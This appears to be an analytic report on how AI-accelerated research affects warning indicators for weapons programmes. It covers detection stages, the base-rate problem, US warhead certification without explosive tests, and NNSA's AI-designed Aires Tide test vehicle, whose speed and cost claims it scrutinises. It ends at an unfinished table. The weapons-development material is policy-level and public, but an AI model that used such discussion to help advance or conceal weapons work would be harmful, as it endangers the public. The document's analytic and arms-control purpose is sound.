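# Warning indicators for weapons developed through AI-accelerated research

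## How weapons programmes give themselves away

A warning indicator is an observable event or condition that gives evidence that a weapons programme, or one stage of it, is under way. Intelligence services and arms inspectors collect indicators so that governments learn about a weapon before anyone can use it. Most indicators start as signatures, which are the physical or digital traces an activity leaves, such as a seismic wave from an underground explosion, a purchase order, or a data centre's pattern of power use. A signature becomes useful when somebody notices it and connects it to a weapon.

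Outsiders learned to detect nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes by watching for the materials, factories, test ranges and people they needed. Artificial intelligence makes this harder because it lets more of the work be done by computation instead of physical experiment, and a simulated explosion produces no seismic wave. How much warning remains depends on how much of a programme can move onto computers.

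### From requirement to fielding

*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) starts from the premise that control of these weapons depends on how hard they are to make and how easily outsiders can detect the attempt. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, wrote the report after the Gulf War. A weapons programme still has to take most of the physical steps it describes.

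A weapons programme begins when somebody in authority decides that the country or group needs a certain kind of weapon. The decision leaves very little evidence outside a few offices. Outsiders hear of it from an agent or a defector, or they notice a budget that does not add up. For biological weapons, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that excessive secrecy around a site might itself indicate offensive intent.

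In the design stage, scientists work out how the weapon will function, and here too the evidence has mostly been the people involved. A veteran of the Soviet nuclear programme could save a new programme years by steering it away from designs that do not work, so the movements of such specialists were worth watching. Computers were a much weaker sign, because a first-generation fission bomb does not require a high-performance one, so the office saw little point in strict limits on computer exports. Biological research is even harder to interpret, since work on an offensive agent and work on a vaccine use the same know-how and laboratory techniques.

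Optimisation turns a workable design into a useful weapon, such as a warhead light enough for a missile or a munition that survives years in storage. For most of the twentieth century, this took many rounds of experiment. Good simulation saves the most work at this stage.

Procurement records become informative once a programme starts building a prototype, because it has to buy parts. Their value is limited because so much of the equipment is dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and weapons purposes. Machine tools are the standard example.

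Testing is the most conspicuous stage. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that outsiders could probably detect nuclear explosions of a kiloton or more, and that long-range ballistic missiles would be easy to detect because they need extensive flight tests. Cruise missiles would be the hardest delivery system to detect because they resemble civilian drones. But the office judged that a state could field a workable nuclear weapon, with reasonable confidence in its yield, without any nuclear test. The United States now maintains and certifies its own warheads without explosive tests, through its stockpile stewardship programme.

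Production has been most revealing in nuclear programmes. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium was "the greatest single obstacle" for most countries seeking nuclear weapons. The cheapest route to one bomb a year, without secrecy, cost about $200 million. Iraq, which wanted secrecy and a larger arsenal, spent ten to twenty times as much. Plants that produce these materials also emit characteristic substances. The office concluded in a later paper that environmental sampling could greatly improve the detection of undeclared work at known sites and could help to find unknown ones. Chemical and biological production is harder to detect. Civilian chemical plants outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one, and some could switch to making nerve agent within weeks or months. The equipment for a large biological arsenal might cost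 less than $10 million.

A weapon is fielded when its users have it and are able to use it. Crews train, and storage sites and delivery vehicles change. These signs are hard to detect when there are few weapons. A handful of nuclear weapons might go unnoticed, and so might the training of the pilots who would carry them.

The stages overlap more than this order suggests. A nuclear programme, for example, usually starts on its material long before it has a prototype.

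Lead time runs from the first detectable indicator to fielding. Usable warning time is the part of lead time left after analysts recognise the indicator, and it can be zero even when lead time is long. Iraq built equipment to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, an old method that uses a lot of electricity, but Western intelligence agencies did not detect the effort before the Gulf War. United Nations inspectors later found some of the machinery in the desert, where Iraq had buried it.

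According to *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), the goal of monitoring a rival's activities, intentions and capabilities is to give policymakers as long as possible to craft a response, whether by deterrence, diplomacy or military measures.

A warning can be based on intent or capability. Intent-based warning requires evidence that an actor has decided to build or use a weapon, such as an order or a defector's testimony. Capability-based warning requires only evidence of what the actor could build. With nuclear material, evidence of capability is also strong evidence of intent. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, apart from the recognised nuclear powers, may not run a plant for such material outside international safeguards, with an exception for naval reactors. Finding an unsafeguarded plant is therefore close to proof that it is meant for weapons.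 A chemical plant that could make nerve agent is not comparable proof, and in biology capability is even weaker evidence of intent.

### Why analysts want several indicators

An enrichment plant has to get rid of a lot of heat. *Uranium Signatures*, a technical account of how such plants can be detected, includes the case of Al-Tarmiya in Iraq, where the heat going into the air or the river Tigris might well have been visible once the plant was running. But many kinds of plant give off heat, so the signature is most useful for tracking when a known facility starts and stops. To judge an unknown facility, an analyst has to combine it with other evidence.

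When weapons programmes are rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector watches 1,000 chemical plants and that one of them makes nerve agent. The base rate, meaning the share of all observed cases that are weapons-related, is then one in a thousand. If the inspector's test flags 90 per cent of guilty plants and 5 per cent of innocent ones, it will flag about fifty innocent plants, and any single alarm will have a less than 2 per cent chance of being right.

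Adding a second test with the same error rates, and counting only plants that fail both, raises the chance that such a plant is part of a weapons programme to about 24 per cent. A third test raises it to 85 per cent, but requiring a plant to fail all three means missing the real weapons plant about a quarter of the time.

Combining several warning signs works only if their errors are independent, and often they are not. A pesticide factory may buy corrosion-resistant pipes and also release residues that resemble those of a chemical agent, both for the same innocent reason, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Analysts therefore try to combine different kinds of sources, such as satellite images with purchase records, or chemical samples with testimony. They also do this to make cheating harder. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that inspectors who watch a single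 point, even a crucial one, let a cheater concentrate on defeating them there, and it wanted an interlocking web of declarations, inspections and data analysis instead.

More data does not correct bad judgement. Balakrishnan and colleagues list the ordinary ways analysts fail: they misread a signal, misjudge a source's credibility, or never learn that a relevant source exists.

### What AI speeds up

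According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the general-purpose AI systems of 2026 can search and summarise large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse technical material and help plan multi-step work, though unevenly. In a weapons programme, a model can help with design and optimisation by reading the literature, writing simulation code and searching many candidate designs for the few worth prototyping. All of this uses compute, meaning chips, the data centres that hold them and the time they run.

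Materials, manufacture, most testing and the training of crews remain physical, so how much the faster thinking matters depends on the weapon. It matters less than one might fear for a first-generation nuclear bomb, because design was never the slowest step and uranium must still be enriched, however good the simulations are. Biotechnology already depended more on information than on capital in 1993. Faster thinking matters most for software-only weapons, which have no components to manufacture before use, so nearly the whole programme can run on computers.

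*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, presents the strong version of the case for acceleration. It argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the paper estimates that AI's cognitive work grows about twenty-five-fold a year, through better training and more chips to run the trained models. This growth changes little while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort grows at close to AI's pace.

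More effort does not bring progress in proportion, and they allow for that with a standard equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, *A* is its present level, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75 to account for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers working at once speed up progress only about thirty times. They set *β* at 2.4 because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. With these values, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade, or to double roughly every year. In their conservative scenario, which starts when AI matches human researchers, effort rises fivefold a year and produces more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

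To show what this would mean, they imagine the twentieth century at ten times its speed, with the Manhattan Project starting in October 1926 and the bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later. For the real acceleration, they list dangers including engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones and much larger nuclear arsenals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further on the military side, describing AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as a means to "fast-track all future military innovation".

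The main objection is that research takes more than thinking. Somebody has to build the apparatus, some experiments must run one after another, and laboratories and pilot plants take time and money. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this objection themselves and accept that these limits slow progress. They reply that average progress can be rapid even if some fields stand still, that simulation can replace many experiments, and that abundant AI labour would choose and analyse the rest far better. They estimate that physical limits raise the required increase in AI effort from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, still far below what they expect to be available. They are less confident in a footnote. If extra researchers help less and less because the remaining experiments must wait for each other, a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, even before accounting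 for discoveries getting harder, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

Faster research on average across all fields does not help a weapons programme much if metallurgy stands still, because a warhead needs its metal. This follows from what computer scientists call Amdahl's law: when one step of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining step limits the pace. A programme with five years of design and five years of physical work still takes five and a half years if the design goes ten times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the same effect at the AI company Anthropic, where human review became the constraint once its Claude models were writing most of the code.

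The reply about better experiments is the one that should worry an analyst. A programme that needs three well-chosen tests instead of thirty still has to run physical tests, but there are far fewer chances for anyone to notice it.

Most of what is known about how much research AI does today comes from the companies that sell it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and that Anthropic derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. A month earlier, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company had said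 that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Such numbers warrant caution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey on model use offered little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The 26 per cent figure rests on a different method, but it is still a company's measurement of itself. It also concerns AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers, so it provides little information about work that needs a furnace or a firing range.

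Some possible indicators come from the physical stages of a weapons programme, and others from the computers on which more of the design work is now done. At least one case casts doubt on each indicator.

| Indicator | What an observer looks for | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explosions, flight tests, test vehicles | American warheads certified without explosive tests; the Aires Tide test vehicle; the disputed Chinese test of June 2020 |
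| Procurement | Orders for computers, equipment and supplies | Computers bought for China's nuclear weapons laboratory; Iraq's growth media, the nutrients in which microbes multiply |
| Compute | The workload, or kind of task, that a chip is running | Identifying a computation from a chip's power draw |
| Laboratories | Buildings and equipment; orders to automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that software specifies | Iraq's growth media and today's automated laboratories |
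| People | Specialists, staff numbers, defectors | The Soviet Biopreparat programme |
| Code | The malicious program itself, on somebody's machine | Malicious software found before and after its use |
| Provider records | Activity that an AI provider, a company running a model for outside users, can see; its misuse reports on the accounts it banned | Weapons projects in Anthropic's account records; biology research whose purpose cannot be read |

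## American nuclear warheads certified without explosive tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in Nevada on 23 September 1992. TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* counts 1,030 devices that the country has exploded since 1945, about half of all nuclear tests in history. In October 1992 President Bush signed a law that strictly limited further tests, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Since then the government has kept its warheads in service through stockpile stewardship, which replaces explosions with inspections, smaller experiments and simulation.

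Stewardship, which began long before today's AI, is an early case of weapons work moving in silico, meaning that computation does what physical experiments used to do. The programme no longer produces its most conspicuous signature, explosive tests, but it still needs large buildings, rare materials, a lot of money and the records of the old tests, which no other country can buy.

The present system began in August 1995, when President Clinton decided to negotiate a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He ordered the weapons laboratories to report every year on whether the arsenal was still safe and reliable. The Senate rejected the resulting treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts that anyone could maintain warheads without explosive tests.

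### How the laboratories build confidence

To certify warheads, engineers first withdraw some from service, X-ray a few and take others apart, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US government by an expert committee. The laboratories call this surveillance and have done it since 1958. Planners originally chose how many warheads to examine so that, if a type had a particular defect, inspectors would very probably open a defective one within two years.

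When inspectors find a crack or corrosion in a warhead, the laboratories have to work out whether it would still explode as intended. Before 1992 they could find out by exploding one. Now they simulate the explosion. Computers did most of the design work even in the testing era, but a two-dimensional calculation cannot represent a crack on one side of a weapon. Three-dimensional models can, but they need far more computing power. The computing capacity available to American weapon designers grew about 100,000-fold between the mid-1990s and the 2012 study.

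Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American warheads. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, Williams (2026) said that the agency's largest computer, El Capitan, runs at 1.8 quintillion calculations a second.

A simulation is of little use until it has been checked against a real event. The laboratories can simulate devices they exploded before 1992 and compare the results with measurements from those tests. They also run new experiments that each reproduce part of what happens in a warhead.

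Hydrodynamic experiments are named for the way metal flows like a liquid when high explosive compresses it. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, scientists detonate a mock-up with another material in place of the plutonium. Two X-ray machines at right angles photograph it as it collapses, almost up to the moment a real weapon would explode. The scientists then check whether each part was where the code had predicted.

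Subcritical experiments use real plutonium but cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They show how the metal behaves under sudden shock. American scientists carry them out in tunnels at the Nevada test site, where NNSA is building two more test beds.

Laser fusion reaches temperatures and pressures that chemical explosives cannot. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a tiny target to make its hydrogen fuse. In April 2025, a target that received 2.08 megajoules of laser energy released 8.6 megajoules. These experiments test whether scientists' codes have the physics right under conditions close to those in a nuclear explosion, but they don't show whether a particular warhead works.

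The laboratories then express all this in common terms, as a margin and an uncertainty. A modern warhead has two stages, and the first, called the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin *M* is the difference between the best estimate of a quantity such as the primary's energy release and the lowest value at which the weapon still works. The uncertainty *U* is how far off those two figures might be.

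$$\text{confidence ratio} = \frac{M}{U}$$

Suppose a primary must release 10 units of energy, the code predicts 16, and the uncertainty is 2. The margin is 6, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is a comfortable 3. If surveillance then finds a fault that lowers the prediction to 13 and raises the uncertainty to 3, the ratio falls to 1 and the warhead needs attention. Engineers can increase the margin by replacing parts or reduce the uncertainty by learning more. The National Research Council found that some American warheads had relatively high ratios and others relatively low ones.

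Each year since 1996, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of American strategic forces have stated in letters whether the country needs a nuclear test to remain confident in its weapons. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate in May 2026 that they had again certified the arsenal, TASS reported. The letter writers run the programme and most of their evidence is secret, so outside reviews matter a good deal in the public debate.

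### What outsiders can still see

Every part of stewardship has a physical side, and most of these traces also have an explanation that involves no new weapon.

| Activity | What an outsider might notice | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Orders for large computers; a data centre's power and cooling | Weather forecasting, energy research, commercial AI |
| Hydrodynamic experiments | Firing sites, powerful X-ray machines, explosives | Research on conventional munitions |
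| Subcritical experiments | Digging and traffic at an old test site | Upkeep of the site, or preparation for an explosive test |
| Laser fusion | A very large hall, special optics, scientific papers | Research on fusion energy |
| Surveillance | Guarded transport between bases and an assembly plant | Routine movement of weapons |
| Flight tests | Launches of missiles with mock warheads | Crew training and missile maintenance |
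| Materials | Plants that handle plutonium, uranium and tritium | Civilian reactors, naval fuel |

Tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, is a useful indicator over long periods because it decays, and a state whose warheads need it has to keep making it. Williams told Congress that American tritium production rose from 223 grams in 2007 to 3,300 grams in 2025.

For the United States, the budget is the easiest indicator to read. NNSA asked for $32.8 billion for the 2027 financial year, including $27.4 billion for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Within that sum, Williams's testimony lists $910 million for simulation and computing, $914 million for laser fusion and $1.5 billion for the programme that runs the other experiments. Foreign analysts can read these figures for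 free, but few of the governments that American analysts watch publish anything comparable.

These traces are good evidence that a country maintains a nuclear arsenal, which is usually known already, but poor evidence of change in its weapons programme. Outsiders could work out the date, place and rough size of an explosive test, and a series of tests showed which way a programme was heading. A hydrodynamic experiment looks much the same from outside whether scientists are checking a forty-year-old warhead or trying out a new one.

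### Why the old tests still matter

The National Research Council wrote that the ability to certify weapons rests on physical understanding, computation, continuing experiments and data from past nuclear explosions. The explosion data is the hardest to obtain today. No laboratory experiment reproduces a whole nuclear explosion, so every code contains approximations for conditions that experiments can't create. Designers learned from the tests which approximations worked. They have good reason to trust a code's result for a warhead that resembles one they exploded, but they know less about the size of the error as a design moves further from anything tested.

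The National Research Council judged that other established nuclear powers could probably modify their weapons without tests if they stayed within the range of designs they had already exploded. Russia and China would be unlikely to field a new type of strategic weapon outside that range without several tests of more than a kiloton, which a well-funded monitoring effort would probably detect. A state developing its first modern two-stage weapon would also need such tests to be confident in it.

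A country without an archive of explosive test data cannot make up for it by buying faster computers, because it would have no explosions of its own to compare its simulations with. It could try to steal test data, or carry out tests too small for others to detect reliably. The National Research Council thought that small tests could help such countries gain confidence in inefficient fission weapons, and could help the established powers check their simulation codes. It can be hard to settle whether a small test took place, as with the disputed Chinese nuclear test of June 2020.

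None of this applies to the simplest nuclear weapons. The makers of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 trusted its design without a full test, although it was crude and wasted uranium. The explosion in New Mexico three weeks earlier tested the other American design, the one used on Nagasaki.

South Africa built a small arsenal without a nuclear test. In 1977 a Soviet satellite, and then American ones, found a test site it was preparing in the Kalahari Desert. The government abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure but went on to build six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in 1993, after the country had dismantled them. The test preparations were a correct warning sign, but the absence of a test did not mean that the weapons program had ended. South Africa's uranium enrichment plant, which it kept outside international safeguards, was a more durable indicator.

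In 2012 the National Research Council, like the Office of Technology Assessment before it, thought that a country with no test experience could field a simple fission weapon without a test if it had enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

### The dispute over new designs

Certifying a new warhead through simulation is harder than using simulation to keep an old one in service. Americans argued for years about whether the laboratories could do it for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a programme that began in 2004. The programme aimed to produce a warhead that would be less prone to accidents and misuse than existing ones, easier to build and maintain, and ready to enter service without a nuclear test.

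Supporters of the new warhead were concerned that each refurbishment of the old warheads makes small changes, and that after enough of them a deployed weapon may no longer match the one tested in Nevada. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) reports that some people with the same concern went further and held that only renewed testing could maintain confidence. Supporters of the new warhead thought they could avoid renewed testing by designing in larger margins from the start.

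In March 2007 the National Nuclear Security Administration chose a Reliable Replacement Warhead design from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory over one from Los Alamos. The physicist David Hafemeister called the Livermore design more cautious because it was backed by a test, while the more creative Los Alamos design was not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, the Livermore design's primary came from a well-tested device that had never entered service. The National Academies judged that the margin-and-uncertainty method could contribute to certifying replacement designs like these without tests.

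Congress asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, to check the plan. In August 2007 they concluded that "certification is not yet assured", as the Arms Control Association reported. They found the plan unfinished but did not rule it out. According to passages in Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007), they wanted new experiments, better computational tools and a better understanding of how the results of both connected to the existing test data. In its reply, NNSA accepted their call for wider peer review and promised to consider the other recommendations as it developed the plan.

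Other critics thought the new warhead was unnecessary. Robert Nelson, in *If it Ain't Broke*, argued that the existing arsenal was reliable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) lists further objections: the military had not asked for new weapons, the promised savings were doubtful, and an untested warhead might create pressure to test it.

Two years later, in 2009, JASON studied the worry about drift and found "no evidence that accumulation of changes" from ageing and refurbishment had increased the risk to certification, as Kristensen and Oelrich (2009) report in *JASON and Replacement Warheads*. This made the case for replacement much less urgent. The study could not rule out later problems, since it covered only changes that had occurred by then.

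The Reliable Replacement Warhead never went into production, but in 2012 the National Research Council moved somewhat closer to the view of the warhead's supporters. Ten years earlier, the Academy's experts had treated any change to the nuclear parts as risky. The 2012 committee thought the laboratories could credibly reuse nuclear components from other tested warheads, or use new ones that stayed within the range of American tests. It warned that some of the safety features under discussion would need case-by-case analysis, and that some might require better science than existed.

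The committee also set steady funding, skilled staff, modern factories and good surveillance as conditions, and it found surveillance inadequate. Spending on inspections had fallen from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, and the programme had not supplied the data that designers would need to judge how warheads age. More recently GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that many of the facilities that stewardship depends on are decades old.

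The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, the record of a panel held in April 2012, shows that some defence experts still disagreed after that year's study. But the technical dispute over new warheads is narrower than the political one. JASON, the National Academies and the Livermore designers all tied confidence to tested designs, but differed over how far a new warhead could safely depart from them.

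That question is open again in 2026. Williams told Congress that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. A new team intends to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver something the military can field within another two years. One aim is a better way to destroy hard and deeply buried targets. How closely these designs follow tested ones is not public.

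President Trump ordered the Department of War in October 2025 to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is the one that tests the weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. According to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026), a senior official said in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He also argued that American restraint was an "intolerable disadvantage" because Russia and China were testing in secret, which both countries deny.

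Wright testified in May that he saw no technical need for explosive tests, though he allowed that a president might have other reasons. The United States has the most data from past tests, so it has the least to gain from another round. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) interviewed specialists who expected other countries to respond with tests of their own and catch up in nuclear knowledge.

### What AI adds to the simulations

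HPE and NVIDIA are building the next machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos. Mission will replace the Crossroads supercomputer and do only classified work, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Vision is for unclassified science. NNSA (2025) said Mission would let scientists assess and modernise American nuclear weapons without nuclear tests, and that Vision would extend its work on large AI models and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

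Neither Mission nor Vision is running yet. In *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), Los Alamos National Laboratory expected the first part of Mission later in 2026 and full deployment of both systems in 2027 and 2028. Their central processors should each be more than three times as fast as those in Crossroads. For AI work, each graphics processor should deliver over twelve times the performance of those in Venado, a machine Los Alamos already uses. These are design targets, and they look like a continuation of the hundred-thousand-fold growth of earlier decades.

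The agents are newer, and Los Alamos has built one called URSA that already runs on Venado. NVIDIA describes it as a system that helps scientists think up hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. Ordinarily a person studies one set of results before setting up the next run, and these gaps can take up much of a design study. An agent can shorten them. NNSA (2026) claimed that the new technology could cut discovery "from months to minutes", but the laboratory's own announcement said that this happened in some cases. Neither gave an example from weapons work.

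AI can also approximate the simulation itself. Scientists in many fields train neural networks on the output of a slow code to get approximate answers quickly. For a warhead, this would let designers examine many more variants and combinations of small faults, which would reduce the part of the uncertainty *U* that comes from having tried too few cases. Another part comes from errors in the code's physics. A network trained on the code reproduces those errors and may add its own. Only an experiment or an old test record can expose them, so AI makes a good archive of test records more valuable.

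Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, reached a similar conclusion after a year of surveying and interviewing specialists for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency about the following five to ten years. In their account, AI makes nuclear weapons work more efficient without making the weapons accessible to new countries, and capable states with classified data have the most to gain. They still consider fissile material the main barrier. These expert opinions predate the models of 2026, and Bajema and Zarka warned that the assessment could change quickly.

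Manufacturing limits the established powers too. One American warhead, the W76, contains a material code-named Fogbank. After production stopped, the laboratories and factories needed a substantial effort to make it properly again, and they did not finish recertifying the process until 2008. The 2027 budget request would raise funding for modernising production by 65 per cent to $8.8 billion, more than nine times the sum for simulation and computing. NNSA wants Los Alamos to be able to produce at least 100 plutonium cores by the end of 2028.

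AI therefore reduces outside observers' warning most in the established nuclear powers. Their designers can explore designs that fall between tested weapons faster than before, and the work leaves little trace apart from the machines it runs on, such as the computers bought for China's nuclear weapons laboratory. Parts still have to be manufactured, and new delivery vehicles still have to fly, as Aires Tide, a test vehicle designed with AI, did. If a rival kept to the schedule NNSA has set itself, two years to a demonstration and two more to delivery, and the first two years of work stayed on computers and inside laboratories, observers who had to wait for production would see nothing until half of the four years had passed.

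## Aires Tide, a test vehicle designed with AI

On 24 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced Aires Tide, an 11-foot metal cone that records the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. It carries sensors but no warhead. NNSA built it to show that AI, supercomputers and 3D printing can together take a piece of weapons equipment from design to flight test much faster than before. Flight tests are among the few parts of American warhead work that still happen outdoors, so foreign observers have reason to care how long the work leading up to a test takes.

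To check that a warhead will survive its flight, the laboratories and the armed forces use missiles and aircraft to launch copies without the nuclear material. One test vehicle costs $1–2 million, according to Williams (2026) in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an essay for War on the Rocks. The laboratories also have to fit their tests into a crowded military schedule. With their own vehicle, they could fly tests more often and choose when.

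### Who designed it

Three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, worked with the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes non-nuclear parts for warheads. Los Alamos provided Venado, the supercomputer that ran the AI model. Livermore contributed simulations and used AI to optimise the payload, according to the laboratory's *AI at LLNL*. Sandia ran the wind tunnel and drop tests, and the Kansas City campus printed the body at its Albuquerque site.

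The AI was a commercial model running on classified computers with no outside connection. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, an interview with two of Sandia's project leaders, lists an OpenAI model among the tools. Engineers gave the model their requirements for the vehicle and its payload, and it produced thousands of design options. Simulations on Livermore's El Capitan narrowed them down. Engineers and the model then refined the design over several rounds, and people made the final choice.

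Daniel Turner, who led the project for Sandia, gave SIGNAL Media the example of an engineer who wants to hold the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat as the vehicle falls through the air. For Aires Tide, the AI ran the simulation codes itself, compared the results and produced several options. The physics still came from the laboratories' own codes, so the AI mostly saved the engineers' time between runs.

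Williams wrote that the "principal designer was another machine". This slightly overstates the machine's role, since he also describes engineers setting the requirements, taking part in every round and picking the winner.

Printing the cone's seven pieces all at once also saved time. The pieces fit inside one another, so the printer could make them as a block 18 inches high, which the team then took apart and assembled into the full cone. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the printing took less than six days. The pieces are made of Inconel, a nickel alloy that withstands heat.

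Turner said that one of the project's main difficulties was getting all the sites to communicate and share design files.

### Seven times faster than what?

NNSA (2026) described Aires Tide as "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". The agency was assessing its own project, and its announcement gives no dollar figure, earlier schedule or named vehicle for comparison.

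Sandia's researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026. Sandia came closer to giving a baseline, saying the same process would normally take about two years. That makes the new process nearly five times as fast, whereas NNSA's factor of seven would require the old process to take almost three years. NNSA's wording suggests it may have compared only manufacturing times, in which case its figure is weak evidence of how much faster the design work was.

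The cost claim is also hard to verify. If a vehicle previously cost $1–2 million, the figure Williams gave, a fifteenfold saving would reduce that to roughly $70,000–130,000. Nobody at NNSA has published that lower figure, and Williams estimated "perhaps a tenfold reduction" in the cost of each flight test, not of each vehicle. Turner said the laboratories have data from similar work for comparison, but he gave no numbers.

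Both comparisons probably leave out a good deal of preparation. An industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos getting its AI model to run on Venado, and the Albuquerque printing centre opened only in February 2026. A country starting from nothing would have to pay for such preparation and wait for it to be completed, though it's reasonable to leave it out when estimating the cost of the tenth vehicle.

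No one appears to have independently checked the figures. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) cited NNSA as the source for the reported gains in speed and cost. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *США с помощью ИИ разработали летательный аппарат для ядерного арсенала* ("US uses AI to develop aircraft for nuclear arsenal"), repeated NNSA's claim of a fifteenfold saving.

The flight tests were also more modest than the announcement might suggest. NNSA reported two successful drops from 32,000 feet at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army range in Utah. According to SIGNAL Media, the vehicles were smaller versions dropped from a hydrogen balloon, and the team recovered one. Sandia described the one it dropped on 19 May as half-scale. There is no public record of a flight by the full-size cone.

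The drops showed that the small vehicles could fall stably and record shock and vibration, but they could not show whether the printed cone would survive re-entry. An object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second even with no air to slow it, while a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometres a second and gets far hotter. Engineers who need data on those conditions still use rockets, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes.

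### The case for faster weapons

Aires Tide is the first product of the weapons side of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy, NNSA's parent, leads the mission and is connecting its laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models. Much of the mission is civilian. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, Williams joked that his job was "to run the dark side of that".

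For weapons, NNSA wants to use Genesis to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. In *Remarks at SW21*, a May speech to nuclear weapons specialists, Williams (2026) said the agency would spend $600 million on AI this year and run all its AI work through Genesis. Sandia's team started Aires Tide in October, a month before Genesis existed, so some of the credit Genesis gets for it reflects only how the project was labelled.

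Williams's larger argument is about responsiveness, or how quickly the United States can field a new weapon when a rival does something unexpected. The B61-12 bomb programme began in 2008 and delivered its first production unit in 2021. He wants NNSA's new team to cut such work from ten or more years to less than five. In the September essay he argued that AI and 3D printing ease two old constraints, the shortage of excellent engineers and the high cost of production. He thinks the country could then quickly field nuclear weapons tailored to a particular need, which he calls "prompt, precise, and proportional".

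He expected readers to object that this would start an arms race. He answered that the United States is instead in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on science and manufacturing. If America can quickly match whatever a rival introduces, the rival has less reason to introduce it. In the May speech he also said that Russia and China had kept expanding their arsenals while the United States paused its modernisation after the Cold War.

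This argument has some merit, because a new weapon is worth less to its owner if the advantage lasts two years instead of fifteen. But Williams justifies new American weapons by pointing to the new weapons of Russia and China, and he gives no reason to expect more restraint from those governments when they respond to American weapons. They could also copy much of the method. SpaceX uses the same model of printer for rocket engines, and the AI was a commercial product, although the laboratories' classified data is much harder to get.

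Speed creates another problem, which he does not discuss. A rival that expects months of warning rather than years cannot wait to see what America builds. It has to prepare for whatever America could build, and may start work on its own weapons as a precaution. It would be relying on capability-based warning, which tends to overstate the threat.

The argument also gives NNSA a reason to make its results sound impressive, because fast development can discourage rivals only if they believe it is real. The full-size cone went on display on the National Mall in Washington the day after the announcement.

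### What a foreign observer could have seen

A foreign intelligence service trying to find out about Aires Tide before NNSA announced it would have received the evidence in roughly this order.

| Date | Event | What an outsider could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
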